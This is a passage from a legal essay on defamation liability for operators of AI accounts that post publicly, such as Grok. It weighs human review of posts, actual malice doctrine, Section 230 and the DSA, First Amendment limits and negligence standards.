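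For a private chatbot, both sides of the comparison change. A false reply there normally has one reader. In the spring 2025 sample studied by Bobek and colleagues, the median public reply from Grok got 44 impressions and no likes or reposts. If every view did equal harm, the typical public falsehood would do 44 times as much harm as a private one. But views are a crude measure of harm, because a false reply can hurt the accountant more if its only reader is her biggest client than if 44 strangers see it.

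The median also doesn't reflect the small number of public AI replies that reach huge audiences, since most are nearly as obscure as private ones. An operator can't reliably predict which replies will spread, but it can monitor view counts. Sending every post about a named person to a human reviewer once it passes, say, 500 views would limit the worst harm with little extra work, although the review would come too late for those first 500 views.

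Readers also seem to believe these accounts. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. That makes it harder to argue, as OpenAI did in *Walters*, that readers would not take the output as fact.

The burden is also lower for a public post, because nobody is waiting for it and checking it does not expose a private conversation. Replies from @grok fall in between, because a user is waiting but the conversation is already public.

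A jury is unlikely to do this arithmetic. A plaintiff will more often need an expert, as Mark Walters's case showed, but current practice now offers some evidence. For example, a plaintiff suing over a Grok reply could point out that the same corporate group holds AI-written notes until people approve them. xAI would answer that X displays a note prominently on someone else's post, whereas a reply sits further down a thread, and that no group of volunteers could rate every reply. That answer is good for replies about films and football but weaker for the small share that accuse a named person of wrongdoing.

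### Does reviewing posts make the operator more liable?

An operator might reasonably fear that reviewing its AI's posts will be used against it, and a cautious lawyer could conclude that it is better not to review them. Prodigy became liable as a publisher partly because it screened its users' posts, and a company that checks its AI's posts creates records of what its staff saw. Quinn Emanuel advises AI companies that their current choices about design and record-keeping may affect their liability later.

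Hosts mostly no longer risk becoming liable for content by reviewing it. Section 230 removed that risk in the United States, and Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets hosts look for illegal content in good faith without losing their protection for that reason alone. An operator that posts its own AI's text may not have that protection in the first place. The Hamburg court held xAI responsible for the Campact post without asking whether anyone had reviewed it. If an American court also treated the operator as the publisher, screening posts would not change that status.

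When a private person sues, reviewing posts before publication should usually help the defense, because a working system of checks is the most obvious evidence of reasonable care. The exception is an operator that ignores its own system. If the software flagged a post as probably false and the operator published it anyway to save a reviewer's time, the record of that decision would hurt the defense more than having no filter.

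The objection is stronger when a public figure sues. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that actual malice requires evidence that the defendant seriously doubted the truth of the statement, and that failing to investigate is not enough by itself. The Court acknowledged the complaint that this test "puts a premium on ignorance". An operator may therefore prefer not to have an editor, who could be questioned about any doubts in a lawsuit.

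But an editor who reads a false post and honestly believes it has not acted with actual malice either. Review adds to the risk of liability only when the editor has doubts and publishes anyway, which is conduct the law is meant to make people liable for. Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as actual malice, so an internal memo advising staff not to read the AI's posts, to avoid learning of problems, would be very useful to a plaintiff. Adams also noted that courts may infer malice when a story is so improbable that only a reckless person would have circulated it, so a company probably can't avoid that inference indefinitely by publishing such stories unread.

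There is still some incentive not to review posts, mainly for accounts that post about politicians and celebrities. Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness test would remove that incentive, but only by giving up the actual malice rule.

### Would a duty to review silence lawful speech?

A legislature could settle the matter by requiring review. In the United States, this would raise First Amendment problems, and their severity would depend on the kind of law. Requiring a government office to approve AI posts in advance would almost certainly be unconstitutional. American courts have been deeply suspicious of such "prior restraints" since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down an order that had stopped a Minneapolis newspaper from publishing. A law requiring operators to check their own posts would leave the decision to publish with them, so it is not a prior restraint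 in the same sense. It might still face a demanding test if it applied only to posts on certain subjects, such as accusations against people. All this assumes that courts treat AI posts as speech, or at least protect people's right to read them.

The more practical worry is the one Justice Brennan raised, that booksellers would stock only what they had inspected. An operator who did not want to pay readers could stop its AI from mentioning real people. In the invented example, that would remove 1,990 harmless posts a day to prevent 10 harmful ones. Blocking everything the filter flags, without a reader, would remove about 100 harmless posts to prevent 8. The reader's 5.4 hours therefore mostly serve to let lawful posts through, and an operator under legal pressure has little reason to pay for that time.

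Many of those lost posts would matter. A useful account on local politics has to be able to report that the mayor's brother won a contract, and careful newspapers publish stories like that every day. A rule that made such reporting too risky for AI accounts would mostly benefit people with something to hide.

Brennan was objecting to strict liability, however. A negligence rule doesn't require an operator to inspect everything or guarantee the truth. Liability depends on whether skipping a particular check was unreasonable, and a court can consider how many people were likely to read the post, how serious the accusation was and how burdensome the check would have been. That seems to me a much better fit than a statute listing required procedures, which would soon be out of date and would treat a news company and a student's experiment alike.

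Even a negligence rule can discourage lawful speech if defending against a weak claim costs too much. Adams considered an argument that judges should dismiss weak defamation claims early to protect speech. Delaware decisions had taken that argument from federal courts in Washington, D.C., but she found no Delaware authority that clearly raised the bar for defamation complaints. Someone running a small account with a sensible filter might therefore delete a true post to avoid the cost of defending it in court.

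A legislature could reduce that pressure by rewarding review rather than requiring it. For example, courts might presume that an operator had taken reasonable care if it had a person check accusations against private people before posting them and acted promptly on complaints. The plaintiff could still show that the check was a sham. Small operators would need a lighter standard, perhaps only approving posts that name somebody, or the rule would give another advantage to companies that already employ editors.
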